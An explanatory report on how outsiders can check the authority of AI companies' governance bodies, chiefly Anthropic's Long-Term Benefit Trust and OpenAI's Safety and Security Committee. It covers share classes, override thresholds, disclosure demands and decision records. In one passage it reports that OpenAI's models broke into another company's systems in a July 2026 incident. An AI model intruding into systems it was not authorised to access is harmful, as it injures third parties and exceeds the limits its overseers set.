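# Disclosure demands for checking the authority of AI companies' governance bodies

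## The governance bodies and what it means to verify their authority

Two of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems have each set up a body to hold the company to its mission when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that elects most of its directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit foundation above it, and a committee of that foundation can stop the release of a model. Both companies present these bodies as real restraints. In July 2026, when the economist Ben Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Outsiders can test such claims only if they know where these bodies get their power, which is mostly from company law.

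A corporation acts through its board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them. Stockholders normally elect the board. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, and that these rights push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance those interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's operating company. PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but, as Anthropic conceded, does not make them accountable to the public for how they do it.

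Any further power has to come from documents. The charter (called the "certificate of incorporation" in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated) is the company's basic legal text, which it files with the state and anyone can obtain. It sets out the classes of stock and what each class can do. Most shares carry both a claim on profits and a vote, but a charter can separate the two, and it can create a special class of stock used mainly to elect directors. Bylaws are the company's internal rules for matters like meetings and elections. A trust agreement sets up a trust and specifies who the trustees are, who replaces them, what they must use their powers for and who may change the terms. In a voting agreement, stockholders promise one another how they will vote, for instance for agreed board candidates. Trust and voting agreements are private contracts, and they can remove much of the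 power that a charter appears to grant.

### The bodies at each company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds one share of a special class, with no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, that share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. In practice, that majority is four of the seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the general stockholder vote fills the other three, and that the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of that vote. The trust has seats for five trustees, one of them empty in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four people then serving: Bernanke, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, who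 chairs the trust, the think-tank head Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees own no Anthropic stock and serve one-year terms. The company picked the original five, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

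Published accounts differ on what the trust can do beyond choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) told Swiss investors that the trust can stop company decisions. A few days later, Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reported that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both could be right, since directors elected by the trust can vote a proposal down. But the two descriptions would lead readers to expect quite different behavior from the trust in a crisis. Those readers now include many stockholders, because Anthropic has been a listed company since it closed its share sale in November (Anthropic, 2026).

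OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later built a business underneath it, which it turned into a PBC in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the equity and a special class of stock that lets it appoint the PBC's directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, noted that the Foundation and the PBC had the same directors at the time of the restructuring, except for Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair.

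No trust or nonprofit picks any directors at the other large American developers. Stockholders elect the boards of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), and the founders of all three hold stock with extra votes. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, have enough votes to replace the directors who oversee them.

### What the restructuring agreements gave OpenAI's nonprofit

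OpenAI originally planned to end its nonprofit's oversight role. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, used that position to negotiate with the company. As a result, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes a Delaware statement whose main commitments match the memorandum's. Together, these restructuring agreements are the most detailed public account of what an AI company's governance body may do.

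Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can remove them, as long as the Foundation keeps its special stock. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give that stock up. Not For Private Gain found that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries an equal vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against, about nine-tenths of all the other votes would have to favor removal. That fraction falls as new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake.

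Under paragraph 7, the PBC needs the Foundation's prior written approval to amend its governance guidelines or the charter article that states its mission, or to sell the company or its material assets. It also needs approval to issue more of the special stock, create other stock that votes on directors (with some exceptions for an existing class), or change the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Foundation's stock for harm. These requirements protect the Foundation from having its powers removed by someone else. They are less useful when the Foundation's board is willing to agree, and because the two boards are nearly identical, mostly the same people request and grant approval.

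Under paragraph 8, the PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. The ordinary PBC balancing applies to everything else, so whether directors may weigh those interests depends on whether a decision counts as a safety or security decision. Not For Private Gain faulted the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, for example, where commercial interests and the mission can also conflict.

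Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum, the SSC stays within the nonprofit, and a contract will give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On its face, this is a stronger power than any Anthropic's trust has, because the committee can act on a single product without replacing any directors. Its exact scope is harder to determine, because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board that OpenAI has not published, and it requires OpenAI to give the new contract to the attorney general but not to the public. The Foundation may also change the committee's authority, provided it notifies the attorney general in advance of any material change. California's attorney general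 recorded that the state was relying solely on information and representations supplied by OpenAI.

### Four questions

To ask whether a body "has authority" is to ask several things at once, and the answers can come apart. It helps to separate four of them:

1. What may the body do on paper?
2. Who can take the power away?
3. What does it get to know?
4. Has it ever used the power against resistance?

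The first question is about formal authority, and the founding documents answer it if all of them are available. Even then, a body may not be using a right it has on paper. In early October 2026 the LTBT had the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, but it had been without that majority since May, when a director's resignation left only three of the four filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote.

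An override is any way to cancel, amend or go around a governance body's power without the body's consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, describes one that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. loops looked for this override in the 2026 charter, could not find it, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. After the S-1 came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This matters for judging whose opposition the trustees need to fear, since a reader in 2023 might have pictured outside investors instead.

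A governance body's decision can be overridden without any change to the documents. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had independent directors with power to protect its social mission against its owner, Unilever. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts how in 2021 the directors refused to renew the company's Israeli license over Unilever's objections. The next year Unilever left the independent board in place but overrode its decision by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell there.

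A body's knowledge limits how it can use any of its powers. A committee that can halt a release cannot make much use of that power if it learns about the release or the test results too late. Any account of authority should therefore include information rights, meaning enforceable rights to receive documents, attend meetings or question staff. The chair of OpenAI's SSC may attend all the PBC's board meetings, and Anthropic's trustees may request information from the company, within limits.

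The last question is about practical authority, meaning what a body can do when management or investors object. It is the hardest to answer from outside, because a lack of public conflict could mean either that the company always takes the body's advice or that the body backs down when it meets opposition. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied these structures with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that Anthropic's trust is workable because investors can end it. If investors really dislike what the trustees plan, he expects the trustees to back off. If he is right, the public would see no clash and no override. Fried concluded that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's structure.

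### OpenAI in November 2023

Before OpenAI's restructuring, its nonprofit's directors controlled the business outright. In November 2023 they tested that authority by using a board's most basic power, dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within days the board reversed its decision and reinstated Altman. The directors most concerned with safety lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left the company.

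On paper, the board's authority was about as strong as a board's can be. It could lawfully dismiss Altman, and it did. No investor could vote the directors out, since a nonprofit has no stockholders. Whether they knew enough is a separate matter (former directors have since testified that Altman misled them). But the board failed on the fourth question within a week, without any court ruling or stockholder vote. The directors themselves agreed to the reversal because the company would otherwise have had no staff, so strictly speaking nobody overrode them.

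In October 2023, an outsider who had read all of OpenAI's founding documents would have correctly concluded that the board could remove the chief executive, but this would have been a poor guide to who would be running OpenAI at the end of November. The documents did not cover the employees' leverage, and neither do the 2025 agreements.

Fried instead argues that the directors had too much power, and that using it put investors at risk and left less attention to safety than before. Even if he is right, the episode arguably weakens any claim that rests on formal powers alone, because the directors' cause suffered when they found out, in public, how little those powers could achieve against a united staff. This is only one case, and a board that had explained itself better or prepared the staff might have held out, which is also a reason to look at more than the charter.

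People who want the power of these bodies to be checkable disagree about what to ask for. The most obvious demand is to publish the founding documents, which would largely settle what a body may do and who can stop it. Others would rather see a dated record of each body's decisions, showing what it reviewed and whether anything changed as a result. There is also a case for disclosing what the bodies are told and what staff they have, and for gathering all of this into a yearly report like the proxy statement, the document a listed company sends its stockholders before a vote. Some of the material is too sensitive to publish, so some people would let trusted inspectors examine it in confidence. The most skeptical want something stronger than disclosure, arguing that learning a body has been overruled does little good if nobody can do anything about it.

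## The case for publishing the founding documents

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a supermajority of its stockholders could override the trust, but not the size of that supermajority. The word covers any requirement above one half, so the threshold could have been 60 percent or 95 percent, and the agreement that contained it was private. The following May, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not judge the trust without that number. Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website on AI companies' safety practices, also worried that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough stock to reach the threshold easily.

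If Fried is right that trustees would back off before investors used the override, outsiders could not tell a weak trust from a strong one by watching how it behaved, and what Anthropic had published was consistent with both. Yet the company kept citing the trust as a reason to believe that it would put safety ahead of profit. Supporters of publication think that a company that asks for credit for a legal arrangement should publish its text.

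They also think the text deserves more weight than most corporate documents. A company can reinterpret its own safety policy or quietly drop it, but a trust agreement is a legal instrument that fixes who has power over whom, so its exact wording is crucial, as Stein-Perlman pointed out. Stein-Perlman's post did not call for a stronger trust, and Stein-Perlman allowed that somebody might rightly have power over the trustees in case they acted illegitimately. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish how the trust could change, promise to announce any changes, and say whether the trust had elected the directors it was due to elect by then.

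### What silence implies

Stein-Perlman could think of no serious downside to publishing the agreement, and inferred that the details were probably weak and would embarrass the company. Economists call the formal version of this inference unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981, for the case of a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it for free.

Suppose that companies' trusts vary in strength from 0 (powerless) to 100 (impossible to override), with every strength equally likely. If all companies kept their trust agreements private, the public would assume the average strength, 50, so any company with a stronger trust would gain by publishing. Once those companies have published, the remaining trusts range from 0 to 50 and the public assumes 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 publish too. The next round lowers the average to 12.5, and so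 on. In the end, only companies with the weakest trusts have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers should assume that a company that stays silent has one of the weakest.

This result depends on publication doing the company no harm. Suppose publishing is as bad for a company as losing 10 points of perceived strength. Companies then stay silent if their trust's strength is below some cut-off *x*, where publishing and silence are equally good. At that point, publishing earns *x* − 10, and silence earns *x*/2, the average strength of all trusts from 0 to *x*. The two are equal at *x* = 20, so readers can still infer from silence that a trust is very weak. If the harm is 30 points, the cut-off rises to 60, and readers can infer only that the trust is outside the top two-fifths.

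A trust agreement contains no trade secrets or dangerous technical details, so publishing it should do the company little harm, though probably some. Morley and colleagues called the trust a modest experiment, and a company that expects to revise an experiment may not want a public fight over each revision. They also presented the override as a failsafe that protects stockholders. Investors would want the override to be easy to use and the public would want it to be hard, so any precise figure would have disappointed somebody. A company with a middling trust could have kept quiet for that reason alone.

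The inference also fails when the audience does not know whether a document exists, because a company with an embarrassing document can then look the same as a company with none. Anthropic had publicly said that its trust agreement existed, so the problem did not arise there. It is serious for side agreements, because outsiders can infer nothing from a company's silence about a contract they have never heard of.

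Finally, unravelling starts only if somebody penalizes silence, and few people whom Anthropic depended on seem to have done so. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised by the time the company filed to go public. Large investors could presumably read the agreement privately before they paid, which left the public as the only party unable to see it, and the public had no money to withhold. The silence therefore justified some suspicion and a firm request for disclosure, but the evidence supported little more than the "maybe" in Stein-Perlman's title.

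Stein-Perlman also suggested, as a fallback, letting an auditor read the agreement and publish an impression of it. This would have avoided most of the drawbacks above and settled whether the trust was powerless in 2024. But the impression would go out of date, because the effect of a 75 percent threshold depends on who holds the votes, and Anthropic has since changed that completely. With the full text, any reader can redo the analysis after each change, whereas Anthropic would have to invite an auditor back.

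### What outsiders found in Delaware's files

Anyone could already get part of the answer by ordering Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware, and after the post people did. The charter contained thresholds for amending the trust provisions. Longterm Wiki, an online fact base, recorded that until November 2025 stockholders with 75 percent of the voting power could amend those provisions. An automated check of that entry in May 2026 found that this was one of two ways to amend them, and that the count left out non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares.

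The exclusion of non-voting stock matters a great deal, because Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel said in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards any supermajority. Stein-Perlman later tentatively judged the charter's threshold very reasonable. The trust agreement also lets the company and some groups of long-term stockholders enforce the trust, which had looked like another way to control the trustees, but somebody independent of Anthropic explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries who could sue, so the agreement has to name someone who can. In both cases the facts were better for Anthropic than its silence had suggested, which supports publishing the documents but is also a reason not to read too much into silence.

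The charter left some questions unanswered because it relied on documents that the state does not hold. One earlier version required certain matters to be approved by either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders, but the list of those matters was in a private agreement. In early October 2026, loops examined the version then in force and found a clause for converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock. Conversion required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares, so nobody could use the clause to overrule the trustees.

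loops also found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before some major events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Advance notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. On the other hand, the charter implied that the trust had signed a voting agreement, also private, which might commit it to choosing directors in a particular way. If it did, then the right to fill four seats could be worth much less than it appears. loops wanted both the trust agreement and the voting agreement published at once, though a delay of a month or two for the share sale seemed tolerable.

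A charter can also be out of date while it is still in force. On September 29, 2026, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a republished Reuters report, cited a draft filing showing that the seven co-founders would receive 50.1 percent of the vote through a new company they owned. The charter that loops read a week later included none of this, because Anthropic planned to add it just before the share sale. Anyone who relied only on the public record would have missed the largest change to the company's control since the trust began. On October 22, Bilanz still called the trust opaque.

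### What Anthropic filed in October 2026

Four days later, the agreements became public when Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026) went through them the same day in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The exhibits include five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. The trust agreement and the founders' agreement are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

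Campaigners had asked for the trust agreement for almost two and a half years, but the immediate cause of its publication was securities law. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe who controls it and attach its charter, bylaws and material contracts, and it faces penalties if the filing is false. The campaign may have had a small influence. The rules reserve exhibit number 99 for additional documents that a company wishes to file, so Anthropic may have had some choice about attaching the full text, unless the regulator's staff had asked for it. An AI company that stays private has no such obligation, so there is still reason to demand that it publish its documents.

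The filing divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, which Anthropic and Lichtenberg describe as follows. The "general vote" covers matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | What can end or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None | No expiry date |
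| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes | New shares dilute it |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
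| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | The holder loses it on joining a rival |

While Class F exists, the trust and the founders together elect the whole board. Public investors have no say in this unless the founders disagree, in which case the Class F share follows the split of the Class A votes. The trust elects a majority of the authorized seats, so a vacancy like the one in May 2026 can still leave its directors temporarily without a majority. Popular AI notes that, apart from choosing directors, the trustees can influence the company only by giving advice. Neither investors nor founders vote on who becomes a trustee.

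The earlier dispute was about amendment. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three routes. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or the trustees and directors could do so until the trust gained its board majority. The third route was the override, which required a supermajority that would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Mowshowitz's summary lists the founders and employees as the people who can now use the override, but neither it nor the Reuters report at KSL gives the percentages.

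The filing also provides for the trust's end. According to KSL, Anthropic planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, and said it wanted flexibility in case circumstances change. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but these are a weak substitute for the trust because they leave the judgment to the directors themselves. Experts told the Associated Press (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026) that Anthropic's mechanisms give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Once the founders' share is gone, Anthropic would also split the board into three groups with three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover harder.

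### Who would have to vote together

A threshold is of little use without the holdings. The example below combines the two and treats the old 75 percent figure as an assumption, because the current requirement may be higher and may count votes differently.

The first step is to work out how many votes the founders have. Their Class F share gives them 50.1 percent of the general vote. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, or 1.68 billion altogether. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total and the founders own about a tenth of them. (Each founder's stake is therefore about 1.4 percent. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put the chief executive Dario Amodei's at about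 2 percent.)

If every share outside the Fund were Class A, the founders would hold about 10.4 percent of that class, which would give them 5.2 percent of the general vote (10.4 percent of 49.9). This would bring their total to 55.3 percent and leave 44.7 percent for everybody else. Their true total is a little higher because Amazon, Google and other partners hold nonvoting Class N shares, so the founders own more than 10.4 percent of Class A. New shares sold to the public reduce their total slightly.

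| Situation, if changing the trust takes 75 percent of the general vote | What an override needs |
|---|---|
| All seven founders want it | About 44 percent of the other Class A votes (19.7 of 44.7 points) |
| The founders are united against it | Impossible, since the others have at most 44.7 percent |
| The founders cannot agree, so Class F follows Class A | 75 percent of Class A votes |
| Class F has ended | 75 percent of Class A votes |

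At a threshold of 85 percent, the founders would need about two-thirds of the other votes instead of 44 percent. Outside investors could not remove the trust's powers in either case if the founders all opposed it.

Mowshowitz's reading suggests instead that each class votes separately. Employees' Class E stock carries votes on a few specified protections. If changing the trust is one of them, the founders would need the required proportion of employees and might not need any investor. A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes, so four people could supply the founders' half of that coalition. Under either method, no override can succeed while the founders all oppose it, and outside investors become decisive only if the founders split or their share lapses. Even then, a separate employee vote, if the agreement requires one, might block the investors.

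This coalition resembles the one that defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023, except that at Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right, it would also have a legal right to prevail. Employees own ordinary stock too, so they would lose money if the trust held back a profitable model. But Anthropic's staff, many of whom joined because of its stated concern for safety, might side with the trustees, in which case the employee vote would protect the trust from the founders. Readers can learn from the documents that the staff may be decisive, but not which side they would take.

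### Which fears the text bore out

Stein-Perlman was right that the trust's powers could be taken away without its consent. The fear that Amazon and Google might do it proved wrong, because their Class N stock has no vote on such matters unless the law gives it one. Investors as a group also can't do it alone while the founders are united. Fried's prediction about investors therefore needs adjusting, at least while Class F lasts. The trustees have most reason to fear displeasing the founders, two of whom are the company's chief executive and president.

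Few outsiders worried about this in 2024, and they could not have learned it from the documents then, because the Class F share did not exist. The 2026 filing therefore cannot show whether the trust was weak when Stein-Perlman wrote, but it does show that the trust now depends partly on the self-restraint of the people it is supposed to check. Somebody who trusts the founders more than the stock market may think this is the best available arrangement. The case for publication holds either way, because people could not have debated the arrangement without the text.

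The wider debate continued after the filing. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than three weeks after the exhibits appeared, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when safety and profit conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the AP that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. The founding documents can show who has final authority, but not whether a trustee would use it.

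### What to ask for

Anthropic's example suggests that a demand for "the trust agreement" is too narrow. Campaigners could ask any AI company that claims to have an independent governance body for the following:

- **The charter and bylaws, with past versions and planned changes.** The plan for Class F existed before it reached the charter, so the request should cover amendments that the board has approved but not yet filed.
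- **The agreement that creates the body, in full.** The essential parts are the clauses on amendment, termination and the choice and removal of members. Each percentage should come with a statement of which votes count towards it. At Anthropic it is also worth checking whether the trust's old right to advance notice survived the listing.
- **Every agreement about how people will vote.** Rijo found two irrevocable proxies (permanent permissions to vote someone else's shares) that give Anthropic's chief executive the votes of two charities. The inventory includes a stockholders' agreement, but no document called a voting agreement. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, in which case the one that the trust apparently signed may never become public.
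- **Who holds the votes, class by class.** The calculation above would be impossible without this, and it needs updating whenever the holdings change much.
- **Funding contracts that a safety decision could affect.** An investor without votes can still have leverage. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and Anthropic blacked the targets out. A delayed model might cause the company to miss one, and outsiders have no means of telling how close it is.
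- **A reason for each redaction.** American securities rules allow a company to omit terms from material contracts if it treats them as private or confidential and they are not material, meaning important to investors. A figure of little importance to an investor might matter a lot to someone trying to work out whether a trust can afford to say no.
- **A signed statement that the list is complete.** This is the remedy for side agreements. It turns silence about an unknown contract into a false statement if the contract later comes to light.
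- **Publication of every later amendment.** There is a precedent at Meta, which set up an independent board to review its decisions on users' posts. The Oversight Board (2023) published the deed that amended its trust agreement along with a complete updated copy, so a reader can see which clause was deleted and which was reworded. In that text Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts. The phrase is softer than a plain promise to follow them, and a summary could easily have lost it.

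The most important documents OpenAI has not published are the two that the SSC's power to halt a release rests on. One is the contract that gives the SSC an approval right, and the other is the resolution that the nonprofit's directors adopted by written consent in September 2024. OpenAI has not published the Support and Services Agreement between the Foundation and the PBC either. From the memorandum's summary alone, an outsider cannot tell how the contract defines a safety matter, whether the PBC can dispute a decision to halt a release, or who could enforce that decision if the company went ahead anyway.

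## The case for publishing a record of safety reviews and delays

If OpenAI published both missing documents, outsiders would know when the SSC may halt a release, but not whether it had ever done so. People who want a dated decision record consider the second fact more important, because a power can lapse through disuse while its text stays the same. A power can also prove ineffective the first time somebody uses it, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023.

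Decisions also help settle what the text means. OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' interests on "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a September update that OpenAI had never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The attorneys general supplied part of a definition, as Not For Private Gain had noted after the restructuring, by counting all actions and decisions of the SSC's members as safety and security issues. The mission-only rule therefore applies at least to whatever the committee takes up, and outsiders would learn more about the rule's scope from a list of those matters than from the phrase itself.

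### What Kolter told the court

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, Kolter testified on May 12, 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying models, and that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

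This was sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, so it deserves considerable weight. But Kolter had a stake in the answer, because he chaired the committee whose usefulness was in question and its company was a defendant. He also spoke of requesting a delay, although the memorandum lets the SSC *require* one. His phrase "sort of formally" leaves unclear whether the committee passed a resolution or the chair made a phone call.

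Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with paragraph 11, which covers the power to halt releases, based on this testimony. That seems fair if the question is whether the committee can get a release delayed at all. But by Kolter's account management never objected, so the two delays are weak evidence of practical authority. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

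Kolter's published answers don't cover which models were late, when, why or for how long. A three-day wait for a missing test report would be routine, while a three-month delay over a dangerous capability would be a serious exercise of power. The dates would show whether either formal delay came after the restructuring. The committee gained its power to delay launches in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so the testimony covers almost 20 months, of which only the last six or seven came after the restructuring. If both delays came before it, they are evidence about a committee that relied on a board resolution, and nobody has yet seen the newer contractual right in use.

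In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for a summit of governments in Paris, said that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, but gave no example. That November, Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the SSC's remit ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Kolter answered much the same question only at a trial six months later, in open court, and no obvious harm followed. That makes it harder to argue that the bare number of delays has to stay secret.

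### What has come out since

OpenAI has talked about delays more openly since the trial, but mostly without mentioning the committee. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding up a model called Astra. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own risk scale. On September 28, OpenAI announced a delay to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

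Both delays came after Kolter's testimony, so neither can be one of the two Kolter mentioned. Neither Beaumont's report of the September decision nor *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), a commentary published the next day, mentions the SSC. The committee may have ordered the delay, or management may have decided on its own and told the committee later. The public announcement is consistent with both, although they are opposite cases for anyone judging the SSC.

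The two accounts disagree on what OpenAI decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while Jackson wrote that the company was scrapping a release planned for October and would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. If Jackson is right, OpenAI might release a closely related model but never one named GPT-6.1 Astra, and an outsider would struggle to say how long the delay had lasted.

In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) wrote that the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra. Сизов also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents, and that the company had not replied when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of its handling of safety since those incidents.

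The appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board and the SSC prompted that report. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of the appointment, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a good standard, but outsiders currently cannot apply it to Christiano's committee.

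Not For Private Gain want OpenAI to say when and how the SSC has required safety measures or delayed models. They also ask what part the committee played in the decisions before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A published record could routinely provide this information. It would also show whether the committee had looked at GPT-5.3-Codex, whose release some critics claim broke California's AI safety law.

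### Appointments and vacancies at Anthropic

Even less is public about decisions at Anthropic, and nearly all of it concerns who holds which seat. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Stubbs's appointment in October filled one of two vacancies. The other had opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper, but he went to work for the management that the trust is supposed to check. A reader would want to know what the trust decided in his last months there and whether he took part in those decisions while discussing the job.

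Kahn says the trustees' advice deals especially with AI's risks and its effects on society. No example of that advice is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has ever rejected any. No refusal or delay by the trust is publicly known either, nor is any case of Anthropic's board stopping a release that management wanted.

The trust has no power to halt a release, so comparing this silence with Kolter's two delays doesn't show that the trust is the weaker body. Its record would need different entries, such as directors it elected or chose not to replace, advance notices it received, and advice it gave, with management's answer. The record would also need to cover inaction. The trust went for months in 2026 without the board majority it was entitled to, and a log of actions alone would have been blank throughout. From an entry such as "seat vacant since May, two candidates interviewed,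 no decision," readers could have judged whether the trustees were choosing carefully or neglecting the vacancy.

### What a decision record would contain

The table sets out a record for a committee that reviews models before release. The right-hand column is an invented entry about an invented model, with two redactions.

| Field | What goes in it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date referred | When management sent the matter to the committee, and the launch date planned at that point | March 2, 2027; launch planned for March 16 |
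| System | The model, the base model underneath it and the intended use, including use inside the company | "Heron 3", built on base model H-12; public release |
| Material supplied | Each report the committee received, who wrote it, and anything it had to ask for | Reports by safety staff and one outside tester. On March 5 the committee asked for logs of the failed tests, which arrived on March 11 |
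| Time allowed | Days between receiving the full material and the planned launch | 5 |
| Decision | Cleared, cleared with conditions, delayed or refused, and whether this was a request or a binding order | Delayed by binding order, March 15 |
| Conditions | What has to change, and who checks that it has | Retrain, then repeat the deception tests, with the outside tester confirming the results. *Second condition withheld: it describes a security flaw not yet fixed* |
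| Dissent | The vote and the minority's reasons | 3 to 1. The minority would have allowed release with closer monitoring. *Name withheld* |
| Management's response | Accepted, disputed or ignored, with the date | March 17: argued that the tests did not need repeating, then complied |
| Date of release | The actual date, or "abandoned" with the name of any successor | April 9, 24 days late |

Several of these fields address gaps in what is known about OpenAI. The "Decision" field distinguishes a request from an order because Kolter's wording did not. The "System" field includes the base model so that a company cannot end a delay by launching much the same system under a new name.

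Management's response is the most informative part of the invented entry. Managers disagreed in writing and then did as the committee required, which is direct evidence of the committee's practical authority. Nothing published about the SSC contains such evidence. The "Time allowed" field can be nearly as informative. Heron 3's committee nominally had two weeks but had only five days with the full material, and a committee that regularly gets five days is probably not doing much reviewing.

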